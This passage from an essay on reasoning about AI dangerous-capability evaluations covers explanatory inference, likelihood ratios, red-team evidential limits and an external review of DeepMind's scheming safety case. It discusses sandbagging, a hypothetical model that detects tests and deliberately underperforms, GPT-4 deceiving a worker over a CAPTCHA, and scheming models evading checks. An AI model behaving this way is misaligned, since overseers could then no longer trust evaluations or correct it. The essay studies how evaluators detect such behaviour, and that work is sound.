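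The third step is the difficult one. Weak tools, refusals, faulty tasks or sandbagging could also have produced the score of 4. But each of these would probably affect the results differently, so the evaluator can look for an observation that favours one explanation over the rest.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the capability | It solves the tasks that human experts finish fastest and fails the ones that take them longest |
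| The tools are weak | A human expert fails the same tasks with the model's tools but solves them with her own |
| The model refused | The transcripts contain refusals, and a version without refusal training solves those tasks |
| The tasks are faulty | An expert with her own tools can't finish them even by following the official solution |
| The model is sandbagging | Its score changes when the evaluator changes only what she says will happen if it scores highly |

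Together, these observations narrow the possible explanations of the scores, though none is conclusive. A careful sandbagger could fail the longest tasks on purpose, and long tasks also give a weak tool more chances to break.

Suppose the model solved only the four tasks that experts finish fastest, out of 20. Three transcripts contain refusals, and a version of the model without refusal training solves one of those three tasks. An expert using the model's tools solves 19 tasks, and the last is impossible because a server never starts. Changing the stated consequences of a high score does not change the model's score. The best explanation is a mixture of limited skill, one refusal that lowered the score, and one broken task. A fairer score would be 5 out of 19.

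Sandbagging is still possible, but it explains the results less precisely than limited skill does. Lipton noted that people who ask for an explanation often want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Limited skill explains both why the model solved 4 tasks rather than 10 and why it solved these 4 rather than 4 others. Sandbagging could explain only the number, because a model that fails on purpose could have failed any of the tasks.

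Woodward (2024), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, contrasts inference to the best explanation with inference to the only explanation. An evaluator would prefer the second. If an expert solves the tasks with the model's tools, for example, weak tools hardly explain the model's failures at all. Ruling out rival explanations in this way supports her conclusion much more firmly than judging one of five plausible hypotheses to be the simplest.

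### Abilities that nobody can observe

Psychologists have long argued about this kind of inference because they can't observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They observe answers to questions and propose an ability or trait to explain the pattern in those answers. For example, people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on puzzles with shapes, and a general mental ability would explain why.

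In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl asked what could justify a claim to measure something unobservable. They wanted psychologists to set out a theory that connects the trait to other traits and to behaviour, and then check the theory's predictions. If a predicted result doesn't appear, the test may not measure the trait, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. This approach is close to the predictive method and also faces Duhem's problem. So an evaluator can posit a hidden capability and still test it mainly by its predictions.

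Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden gave causal explanation a more central role in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), arguing that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They were writing about people, but their definition also applies to AI models. If refusals pulled a model's score down to 4, the score doesn't measure skill at network attacks, even if it predicts how the model will behave after release.

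A pattern of scores can have more than one explanation. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas and colleagues showed that scores on different mental tests would correlate even without a general ability, if separate abilities helped each other grow during childhood. A psychologist who sees only the correlations can't tell which explanation is right.

### Every score presupposes a theory of capability

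Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluators make the same kind of inference as psychologists but usually leave out the theory. A score is evidence of a capability only given some account of what it means to be capable. The paper compares several such accounts, most of them from educational and psychological testing.

The simplest is classical test theory, in which a score is a true score plus random error. The theory assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to ability, so the evaluator can use the percentage of correct answers as her estimate. Jo and Wilson say that nearly all AI evaluations implicitly rely on these assumptions. For the model in the example, the estimate is 20%, whichever four tasks it solved.

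In a basic version of item response theory, the probability that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. The probability is 0.5 if the two are equal and 0.12 if the difficulty is two units higher. Fuller versions also give more weight to tasks that separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply. Two models that each solve four tasks can then get different ability estimates if they solved different tasks.

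Other theories divide capability into skills. A task might require both finding a flaw and moving from one machine to another, so a model lacking either skill would normally fail. A single missing skill could therefore explain all sixteen failures. These theories also allow for slips, when a model with every required skill still fails, and for lucky guesses. In a more elaborate version, some skills depend on others.

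These theories come from work on people, and Jo and Wilson doubt that AI errors behave like human ones. A person's slips may be roughly random, but a model's answers shift systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the surrounding conversation. A prompt that suits a model badly can lower its score on every task, so adding tasks with the same prompt won't average the effect away.

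Researchers tested the effect of wording on seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using eight simple tasks such as picking the word that rhymes or spotting sarcasm. They gave the models 20 rephrasings of each question and compared the average score with the score on the original wording. The two differed by up to 15 percentage points. On the rhyming task, one model scored lower on the original wording than on average, while two others scored higher. On individual questions, a typical rephrasing moved performance by 10 to 50 points from the average.

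Some rankings also changed. On questions about causation, the smallest Gemma model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it across the rephrasings. In a smaller test of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, scores with the original wording differed from the average by roughly 0 to 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions. These are older models and none of the tasks was dangerous, so the numbers don't carry over to a current cyber evaluation, but they show that an evaluator can't assume wording has a negligible effect.

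Jo and Wilson then analysed the same answers with four theories. One Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks, but item response theory produced a lower ability estimate for the easier one. The two skill-based theories gave different estimates of social reasoning. Many models did badly at recommending films, and the simpler theory could explain this only as weaker social reasoning. The other theory also included knowledge of the world, so limited knowledge of films could explain many of the same errors, and its estimates of social reasoning were much higher.

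Jo and Wilson want evaluators to say which of these theories they are using, and propose an "Evaluation Card" for doing so. They don't claim that any one of the theories is correct. They argue that an unclear account of what a score measures can hide the ways a model fails. This is their answer to the objection that benchmarks only need to predict what happens in use, whatever the scores mean, though they agree that prediction matters.

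The predictive view also needs a theory of capability. The evaluator calculated a probability of 0.006 for a score of 4 or lower by assuming that all 20 tasks were equally hard for a capable model and that the results were independent. Suppose instead that a capable model solves ten of the tasks 90% of the time and the other ten 10% of the time. It would still average 10, but it would score 4 or lower only about once in 18,000 runs. Or suppose that every task uses the same style of prompt, which has a 50% chance of suiting a capable model. If the model solves 75% of the tasks when the style suits it and 25% when it doesn't, the average is again 10, but the chance of 4 or lower is about 1 in 5. So an evaluator can't calculate how surprising the score is without some idea of how capability produces scores.

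### Explanations that also predict

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to build one account of capability that both explains and predicts models' performance. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge, and used a language model to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. They then estimated each model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

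A model's failure on a question may now be explained by the question requiring more of an ability or more knowledge than the model had. The ratings also showed what the benchmarks were testing. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required specialist knowledge, so a low score might not indicate poor reasoning.

The researchers also used the ratings to predict whether models would answer new questions correctly, with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. As with Chan's yes-or-no predictions, how impressive that is depends on how often the models succeed anyway. It is more telling that the ratings predicted better than methods that worked directly from the questions' text, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

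This makes the two views look less opposed. A defender of prediction can say that the ability profiles deserve belief because their predictions came true, and a defender of explanation can answer that the predictions carried over to new tasks because the profiles captured something about why models succeed and fail. Both seem right, and an evaluator who can get both kinds of support has no reason to give up either. For dangerous capabilities she often can't get both. The most harmful tasks may make demands beyond anything in the test set, and then she has to rely on the explanation in a range where nobody has checked its predictions.

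### The true explanation may not be on the list

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that people frequently use inference to the best explanation, but its exact form and justification remain controversial. In the best-known objection, Bas van Fraassen argues that we can compare only the explanations someone has thought of, and if they are all false, the winner is merely the best of a bad lot. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) add in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that even if the best of all possible explanations were always true, we would still need a reason to think it was among those we had thought of.

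Scientists have often had to choose among theories before anyone had thought of a better one. In the nineteenth century, Darwin, Galton and Weismann each defended a different false theory of heredity. Nobody proposed the chromosome theory, which explains heredity better than any of theirs, until the early twentieth century. An evaluator's list of five explanations for a low score may also be incomplete, as it would have been before anyone thought of sandbagging.

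Lipton replied that scientists can't rank explanations reliably unless most of their background beliefs are true. They got those beliefs by thinking up and choosing explanations earlier, so they must be fairly good at thinking up true ones. Dellsén objects that scientists can rank hypotheses sensibly relative to false background beliefs. Geologists once rejected continental drift partly because their physics implied that continents couldn't move that fast. Similarly, an evaluator who is sure that a model can't tell tests from ordinary use will rank sandbagging last, which is reasonable given her beliefs.

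She could draw the weaker conclusion that lack of capability is a better explanation than the other four. But a decision about release needs more than that, just as climate policy needs more than the claim that human-caused warming is a better explanation than the available alternatives. Lipton and others therefore add that the best explanation must be good enough. Dellsén objects that scientists who accepted false theories presumably thought those theories were good enough too.

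Dellsén prefers a gradual process he calls explanatory consolidation, in which confidence in an explanation grows as it accounts for more evidence and as repeated attempts to find a better one fail. Davey, in *There Are No Bad Lots*, goes further and argues that the objection refutes only poorly formulated versions of the inference.

Consolidation seems the most useful of these replies for evaluators because they can act on it, by showing the transcripts to outsiders and asking for explanations that aren't on the list. But finding a missing explanation can take a long time. The chromosome theory arrived decades after Darwin's, while an evaluator may have only a few weeks with a model before its release. She doesn't need the exact cause of every failure, though. If the model failed because of an unimagined weakness that it would also have in a real attack, leaving that weakness off the list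 does little harm. The omissions that matter are explanations that would mean the model is dangerous.

### Stories told after the results

Anyone can think up an explanation after seeing the scores. A developer who wants to play down a high score can say that the answers were in the training data, and a critic who distrusts a low one can say that the elicitation was poor. Both explanations are sometimes correct, but they are flexible enough to account for almost any result.

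Defenders of explanatory inference can reply that flexibility counts against an explanation because it makes the explanation less precise. "The elicitation was poor" would explain a score of 7 as well as a score of 4. "The model ran out of time on the tasks that involve more than one machine" is a much better explanation, because it predicts which tasks the model should have failed and implies that more time would help. If the evaluator doubles the time limit and the score doesn't change, she should drop this explanation.

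For example, GPT-5.3-Codex failed OpenAI's Leaked Token scenario, which an older model had passed, possibly because OpenAI had patched a vulnerability in between. To check, someone could run the older model on the patched version. The patch becomes the better explanation if the older model now fails every time, but explains very little if that model still passes easily.

So a good explanatory argument usually includes some predictions, which is a significant concession to the predictive view. The explanatory approach remains distinctive because the evaluator chooses predictions on which the rival explanations disagree. When a prediction comes true, she still asks whether another explanation would have led her to expect the same thing.

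### Seeing minds in machines

People readily attribute thoughts and intentions to machines. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after an early program that imitated a therapist. It could badly distort judgments about which explanation of a score is best. "The model understood the network and made a plan" may seem like a satisfying explanation to someone who would describe even a simple machine, such as a thermostat, in similar terms.

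METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, ran into this problem with GPT-4. During its evaluation, GPT-4 misled a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that people had heavily prompted and guided the model, and that it may have lacked the internal states needed to lie.

Some critics respond with a general rule that *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) calls the overattribution heuristic. Under this rule, behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability in an AI system unless there is a theoretical reason to think the ability is present or absent. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller base that reason on whether the system connects words to the things they refer to, and the psychologist Gary Marcus bases it on whether the system has a certain kind of symbolic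 representation.

Rushing argues that the rule has an absurd consequence. Let H be the hypothesis that the system has the ability, E its success on a test, and A the theoretical feature. He expresses the rule as four conditions:

1. Taken alone, success doesn't change the probability of H.
2. If A is present, success raises the probability of H.
3. If A is absent, failure lowers the probability of H.
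4. Given success, learning that A is present raises the probability of H further.

Together these conditions imply that A is more probable after a failure than after a success. Suppose, for example, that when A is present, the probability of H is 0.8 after a success and 0.6 after a failure, and that when A is absent, it is 0.4 after a success and 0.2 after a failure. The first condition requires the overall probability of H to be the same after either result. If it is 0.5, then A must have a probability of 0.25 after a success and 0.75 after a failure. A rubbish bin that fails to answer our questions would then be more likely to have the special feature than a student who answers them.

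A milder version of the rule allows success to count as very weak evidence. Rushing shows that the gap between the probability of H after a success and after a failure equals the gain from success divided by the probability of failure. If success raises the probability of H by only 0.01 and half of all systems fail, the gap is 0.02, and the absurd result still follows in most cases. With the same gain, a gap of 0.5 would require a failure probability of 0.02, so nearly everything would have to pass the test.

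A critic could say that the rule may just be advice to people who know they read too much into fluent text, rather than a statement about probabilities. Rushing's proof doesn't show that such advice is bad, but it does count against dismissing a success without offering another explanation for it. Rushing suggests weighing the causal models of how a system could have produced the behaviour, and changing one's mind about those models when the behaviour is surprising. He presents this in terms of probability, but it closely resembles explanatory inference.

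The bias also matters less for some evaluations than for others. To judge whether a model can take over a network, an evaluator needs to know whether it would reliably succeed, without having to settle whether it understands anything. The bias matters more for claims about deception, because they usually involve what the model believes or intends.

### Different models with the same outputs

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that performance is an uncertain guide to competence. A model can be right for the wrong reasons, for instance because the questions were in its training data, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. Two imaginary models are extreme cases of this mismatch, and both are a problem for black-box tests, in which evaluators look only at a model's inputs and outputs.

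One system that would get a perfect score is a giant look-up table containing only the evaluation's questions and their correct answers. It couldn't answer any question outside the test. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine that holds intelligent conversations by searching a database of all possible exchanges.

The other model recognises test questions and passes them to a weak component, which answers them poorly. It sends everything else to the rest of the model, which is highly capable. The model as a whole therefore scores poorly on the evaluation but would be dangerous in use.

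Neither imaginary model is meant to be realistic, but an evaluator can describe a look-up table or a hidden switch that would have produced exactly the outputs she recorded, whatever they were. The outputs alone therefore can't show how a model will perform on anything else. She also needs some assumption about how models work. Predictive inference requires one too, because both imaginary models would also pass or fail the test exactly as predicted.

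The look-up table is the easier explanation to dismiss. Millière and Buckner point out that language models memorise some of their training text word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount and demonstrably produce text that wasn't in their training data. An evaluator can also write new tasks after the model has finished training, and a literal look-up table would fail all of them.

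New tasks don't help with the hidden switch if the model can recognise them as tests too. The evaluator could make the tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, or look inside the model. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity. The model then got worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which is good evidence that it had been using the information. In principle, the same approach could reveal a component that changes the model's answers during tests, although finding one in a frontier model would be much harder than studying a known rule of grammar.

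Until someone can do that, the case against a hidden switch depends mostly on background knowledge. The switch is a more complicated hypothesis than a lack of skill, and anyone proposing it has to explain how training would have produced it. Two evaluators can therefore agree about every output and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous, because they differ on how likely training is to produce such a switch.

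## Comparing how probable the scores are under rival hypotheses

A third way to reason from scores is to compare how probable a score would be if the model had the capability with how probable it would be if the model lacked it. On this view, whether the evaluator predicted the score or thought of the hypotheses afterwards makes no difference in itself.

A result supports hypothesis A over hypothesis B if it is more probable given A than given B, a principle the philosopher Ian Hacking called the law of likelihood. The strength of the support is the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) traces the use of the logarithm of this ratio as a measure of the weight of evidence to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War.

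Good gave an example in which a successful prediction counts against the hypothesis that led to it. Suppose we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black ravens, no other ravens, and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven, and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and get a black raven. The hypothesis that all ravens are black correctly predicts the raven's color, but picking a black raven is about ten times as probable in the world with the white one, so picking one is evidence that not all ravens are black.

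### Bayes' rule in odds form

The likelihood ratio tells the evaluator how far to move her belief. To know where she should end up, she also needs to know where she started. This is easiest to write in odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 75%, for example, is odds of 3 to 1. Bayes' rule then becomes:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

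In symbols, with O for odds, H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, O(H | E) = O(H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

Bloomfield and Rushby use a medical test to show why the starting odds matter. The test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people, and 1% of the population has the disease. A positive result is ten times as probable for a sick person as for a healthy one, so it turns odds of 1 to 99 into 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. When psychologists ask people for this probability, the average answer is 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that people are instead reporting how strongly the test supports the diagnosis, and they want safety assessors to say whether they mean the strength of the support or the probability of the conclusion.

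According to *Measuring Confirmation and Evidence* (2000), the most standard measure of support is the probability after the evidence minus the probability before it. This measure can disagree with the likelihood ratio. Suppose one result raises a probability from 10% to 30% and another raises a different probability from 98% to 99.9%. The first increase is much larger, at 20 percentage points compared with 1.9, but its likelihood ratio is only about 4, compared with about 20 for the second. The likelihood ratio is convenient for evaluation reports because a developer and a critic can start from very different odds and still accept the same ratio.

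### The twenty tasks again

In the running example, the model scored 4 out of 20. A capable model, with a 0.5 chance of succeeding on each task, would score 4 or fewer with probability 0.0059. To compare hypotheses, the evaluator also needs a success rate for models that lack the capability. Suppose these models have a success rate of 0.2 because some tasks are easy. Such a model would score 4 or fewer with probability 0.63.

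The score is therefore about 107 times as probable if the model lacks the capability as it is if the model has it. If the evaluator started at even odds, the probability that the model is capable falls from 50% to 0.9%. If she started 90% sure it was capable, perhaps because its predecessor was, the probability falls to about 8%.

Both figures assume that the elicitation worked. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that it failed, and that any model would then solve each task with probability 0.1, whether or not it had the capability. After failed elicitation, a score of 4 or fewer has a probability of 0.957. The overall probabilities of a low score become:

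- capable: 0.9 × 0.0059 + 0.1 × 0.957 = 0.101
- not capable: 0.9 × 0.630 + 0.1 × 0.957 = 0.662

The ratio drops from 107 to about 6.6. An evaluator who started at even odds should now assign a probability of 13%, instead of 0.9%, to the model being capable. One who started 90% sure that it was capable should still think it more likely than not, at 58%.

| Chance that elicitation failed | Likelihood ratio with 20 tasks | Probability that the model is capable, from even odds | Approximate limit on the ratio with more tasks |
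|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 107 | 0.9% | none |
| 1% | 41 | 2.4% | 100 |
| 5% | 12 | 8% | 20 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 13% | 10 |
| 20% | 3.5 | 22% | 5 |

The limit exists because failed elicitation lowers the score on every task at once. However many tasks the evaluator adds, a capable model still has about a 10% chance of a low score. A model without the capability has at most a 100% chance of one, so the ratio can't go much past 10. With 200 tasks, counting 60 or fewer successes as a low score, the ratio is almost exactly 10. She would gain more by improving the elicitation. If she cuts the chance that it fails to 1%, her original 20 tasks give a ratio of 41.

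These calculations treat every score of 4 or fewer as the same result. A strict follower of the law of likelihood would use the exact score, since that is what the evaluator saw. For exactly 4 successes, the ratio is 47 if the elicitation certainly worked and 16 if there is a 10% chance that it failed. The ratio falls less than before because 4 successes is a fairly high score for a model that solves one task in ten. With enough tasks, the evaluator could tell a success rate of 0.1 from one of 0.2, and so tell a lack of capability from failed elicitation. But she can do this only if she knows what scores failed elicitation produces. If failed elicitation makes a capable model perform just like an incapable one, the limit of 10 applies to exact scores too.

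A second team's evaluation can also get past the limit. Suppose that team builds its own tools and prompts, has an independent 10% chance of failure, and also gets a score of 4 or lower. The two ratios then multiply to about 43. If the second team uses the first team's setup instead, its low score adds nothing, because any failure in that setup would affect both scores. Bloomfield and Rushby use the probability calculus to derive a general rule that further evidence helps most when, given the existing evidence, it would be surprising if the claim were false. Another success is unsurprising after a run of successful tests, so they recommend looking for a different kind of evidence.

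The same arithmetic partly answers Duhem's question of which premise to blame for a failed prediction. Starting from even odds, the low score raises the probability that the elicitation failed from 10% to 25%. If the evaluator later learns that the model does have the capability, it rises to 95%.

### The evidential ceiling

Before running a test, an evaluator can also work out how informative it could be. Kaur's preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) does this for tests that count a model's harmful answers to harmful requests. Its hypotheses are about how often the model gives harmful answers, which depends on the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, but the same mathematics applies to capability tests.

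Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result could change the odds, given a fixed testing budget. The result that argues most strongly for safety is a clean sheet, meaning no harmful answers at all. Let n be the number of prompts, p₁ the rate of harmful answers if the risk is elevated, and p₀ the rate if it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio for a clean sheet, with elevated risk on top, is

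[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

and values below 1 favour safety. Kaur applies this to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 44%. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, a clean sheet on the same 520 prompts favours the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. So the rarer the harm, the less its absence shows.

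The size of the ratio an evaluator needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe. To justify release, a test with no harmful responses must then be at least 100 times as probable if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts if the harmful rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. These prompts have to be independent, but real test sets contain many variations on the same request. If prompts come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, 520 prompts provide only about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

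By this standard, however many network-attack tasks the evaluator runs, she can't justify release until she reduces the chance of failed elicitation from 10% to below about 1%.

Kaur also says that for fairly common harms, seeing no harmful answers is stronger evidence than seeing one. This is correct, but a reader of the abstract could easily think the two results favour opposite hypotheses. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the riskier model should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so seeing just one favours the safer hypothesis by about 7 to 1, and seeing none favours it more strongly. Kaur does point out that a single harmful answer can favour either hypothesis, depending on how common the harm is.

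### Discrimination matters more than success

Evaluators often do more than send a fixed list of prompts. An expert may spend days adapting her attacks to a model's answers. To cover such testing, Kaur replaces the harm rates with q₁, the probability that the testing procedure gets a harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀, the probability that it gets one from an acceptable model. If n independent runs of the procedure all fail to get a harmful output, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

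Suppose an expert's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then favours safety by 9 to 1. To match that with fixed prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 4,400 of them. But if the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, one failure favours safety by only 1.5 to 1, and five failures in a row by less than 8 to 1. If it succeeds against 90% of both, its failure shows nothing about which kind of model it faced. An impressive success rate therefore isn't enough to make a failure informative. (Kaur made these rates up to illustrate the formula.)

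The 20-task suite fits the same scheme if a score of 5 or more counts as success. With a 10% chance of failed elicitation, q₁ is about 0.90 and q₀ is about 0.34, which gives the same ratio of 6.6 as before. Besides raising q₁ with better elicitation, the evaluator could improve the suite by replacing the tasks that models without the capability can solve, which would lower q₀.

Kaur warns that evaluators could easily misuse the formula by counting dependent prompts as separate trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each building on the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed.

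The evaluator also has to know q₁ and q₀. She can measure q₁ with a positive control, by running the procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds against them, and that without this number nobody can judge how much evidence a failed attempt provides. Estimating q₀ is harder because she needs models she already knows are acceptable.

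A model that recognises tests creates problems for both the measurement and the formula. If the reference model doesn't recognise them and the new model does, the measured q₁ is too high. If the new model adopts a single strategy once it notices a test, all its answers depend on that strategy, so extra answers can't provide more information about the model than the strategy does. Failed elicitation limits the 20-task example in the same way.

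Kaur concludes that, for very rare harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. Aviation has faced a similar problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that testing alone could establish a failure rate of one in a billion per hour only after about a billion hours, or 115,000 years, without a failure. Regulators certify aircraft anyway because they also have other information. It isn't clear that evaluators of frontier models have anything comparable yet.

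### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

All of these probabilities were invented or assumed. A review of a published safety case describes an attempt to weigh real evaluation results this way.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Broadly, DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the setting it operates in. DeepMind tested for both with proxy tasks and concluded that the model did not have what it would need.

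*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examined this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases that Bloomfield, a coauthor of the review, developed with Rushby. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

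They assessed the evidence along three dimensions:

- **Proxy validity:** do the tasks reasonably represent the capability?
- **Benchmark performance:** do the results robustly show that the model does badly on those tasks?
- **Transfer:** how far do the results support the claim that the model lacks the capability that would matter in deployment?

The stealth results gave moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks. They gave only weak confirmation that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. The reviewers reached the same two conclusions about situational awareness.

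The ratings dropped because the broader claims had more serious rival explanations. A model that plans badly, gives up early or uses tools clumsily would also fail many of these tasks. A deployed model might also learn about its situation from documents, stored memories or earlier sessions, which the tests mostly left out. The evidence was also less varied than it looked, because nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness followed the same pattern. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven as roughly three distinct tests.

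The reviewers expressed their judgments in five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They gave no likelihood ratios because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and more precise arithmetic wouldn't settle the main disputes, which were about construct validity and transfer.

These seem like good reasons. In the 20-task example, changing one assumption about elicitation cut the ratio from 107 to 6.6, and the DeepMind argument depended on many such assumptions. But using words instead of numbers doesn't make the judgements less subjective. In one appendix, the reviewers say that the results of two stealth tests are not much more likely if the model lacks stealth than under several rival explanations. In another, they count the same two tests as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. So it isn't even clear whether those two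 results support the claim or count against it.

The two reviewers who did the weighing valued it because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they reported that its outputs "were not directly useful". They recommend it only if time permits. This is one team's experience with one safety case, but the team includes one of the method's authors, so it is unlikely to have been biased against the method.

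The outputs may also have mattered less because the reviewers had a more basic doubt about whether a model needs great stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any concealment. If an AI model with similar access could do similar damage, even overwhelming evidence that it lacks stealth would not show that it is safe.

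Evidence that supports a claim doesn't necessarily support what follows from that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a pack of cards. Learning that a card is an ace supports the claim that it is the ace of hearts, which is a red card, but it is no evidence that the card is red. They therefore advise assessors to assess directly how well the evidence supports the claim they want to use. For a safety case, the relevant ratio is how much more probable the scores are if the model can't cause the harm than if it can. This can be much smaller than the ratio for the claim that the model fails the tests.

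The reviewers also complained that DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm or described the deployment in enough detail, and that it hadn't ruled out sandbagging. But they praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and possible flaws. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release, and they judged it as if DeepMind had. Some of the gaps would be more forgivable in a research paper.

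Other researchers have since reused the ratings. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case for a company called RobotCorp that includes DeepMind's argument to build confidence. The paper repeats the finding of weak confirmation and, when discussing the argument's poorly defined terms, notes that this part of the case is due to be deleted.

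### Putting a number on a whole safety case

A likelihood ratio concerns one body of evidence and one claim, but a safety case combines many claims, and a decision-maker wants to know how confident to be in its conclusion. In an earlier project, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to answer that question using a fragment of a cyber inability case based on the template by Goemans and colleagues.

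Two methods combine the probabilities of the premises into a confidence in the conclusion. The product method multiplies them and is exact if the premises are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the probabilities that each premise is false and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a lower bound on confidence even if the premises are not independent. The fragment had only seven components, but either method required about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. With less optimistic made-up figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the three main claims, the product method gave a confidence of 20% and the sum-of-doubts method gave zero.

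The team also tried to make the inputs less subjective. They had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, play experts in different fields and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of human forecasters on the Metaculus website. The panel then estimated a 66% chance that evaluators would bias their choice of tasks under pressure, and a 19% chance that a scheming model would evade a fine-tuning check. Over ten repetitions, its estimates typically varied by only a few percentage points. This consistency doesn't show that the 19% estimate is right, and good calibration on news questions is weak evidence that the same model can forecast scheming.

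Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both ways of combining probabilities, but they no longer recommend either for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they say that the two methods always produce very low confidence in the conclusion and largely ignore the argument's structure. Their new method treats premises according to their role in the argument. For instance, if testing and code analysis support the same claim by removing different doubts, having both can raise confidence above what either would give alone. They still suggest using the likelihood ratio to check whether evidence discriminates between a claim and its negation. Assessors then estimate how probable the claim is given the evidence, and carry that probability upwards through the argument.

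*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another method, "Baconian probabilities", which counts how many of the listed defeaters are resolved instead of estimating a probability. A case might score 6 out of 8. Resolving more defeaters should increase confidence, but the method doesn't define by how much, and a simple count gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one.

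Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work with safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. They also cite Graydon and Holloway, who found that proposed methods could give implausible results and said the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them for critical systems.

Words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, with disastrous results. As an example of misleading numbers, they give the Challenger space shuttle. Engineers were seriously worried about its seals in cold weather, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. A rating of "weak confirmation" could be misread as "fair chance" was, since one reader may take it to mean a ratio of 1.2 and another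 a ratio of 3.

### Does the comparison replace the other two views?

Comparing likelihoods keeps much of the predictive view. A likelihood is a prediction with a probability attached, and Giere's two chances of error are enough to calculate the likelihood ratio for passing or failing a test. The ratio also explains why Poisson's bright spot was better evidence for Fresnel's model than the straight-edge patterns were. When a prediction fails, Bayes' rule gives how much the probability of each premise should change.

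Much of the explanatory view can also be expressed in terms of probability. A plausible explanation has a high probability before the evidence comes in, and a precise one makes the exact result probable. Suppose the model solved the four tasks that experts finish fastest, and that a model with limited skill would have a 50% chance of producing that pattern when it solves four. If a sandbagging model picks its four successes at random from the 20 tasks, it has a 1 in 4,845 chance of producing the same pattern. The pattern therefore favours limited skill by more than 2,400 to 1.

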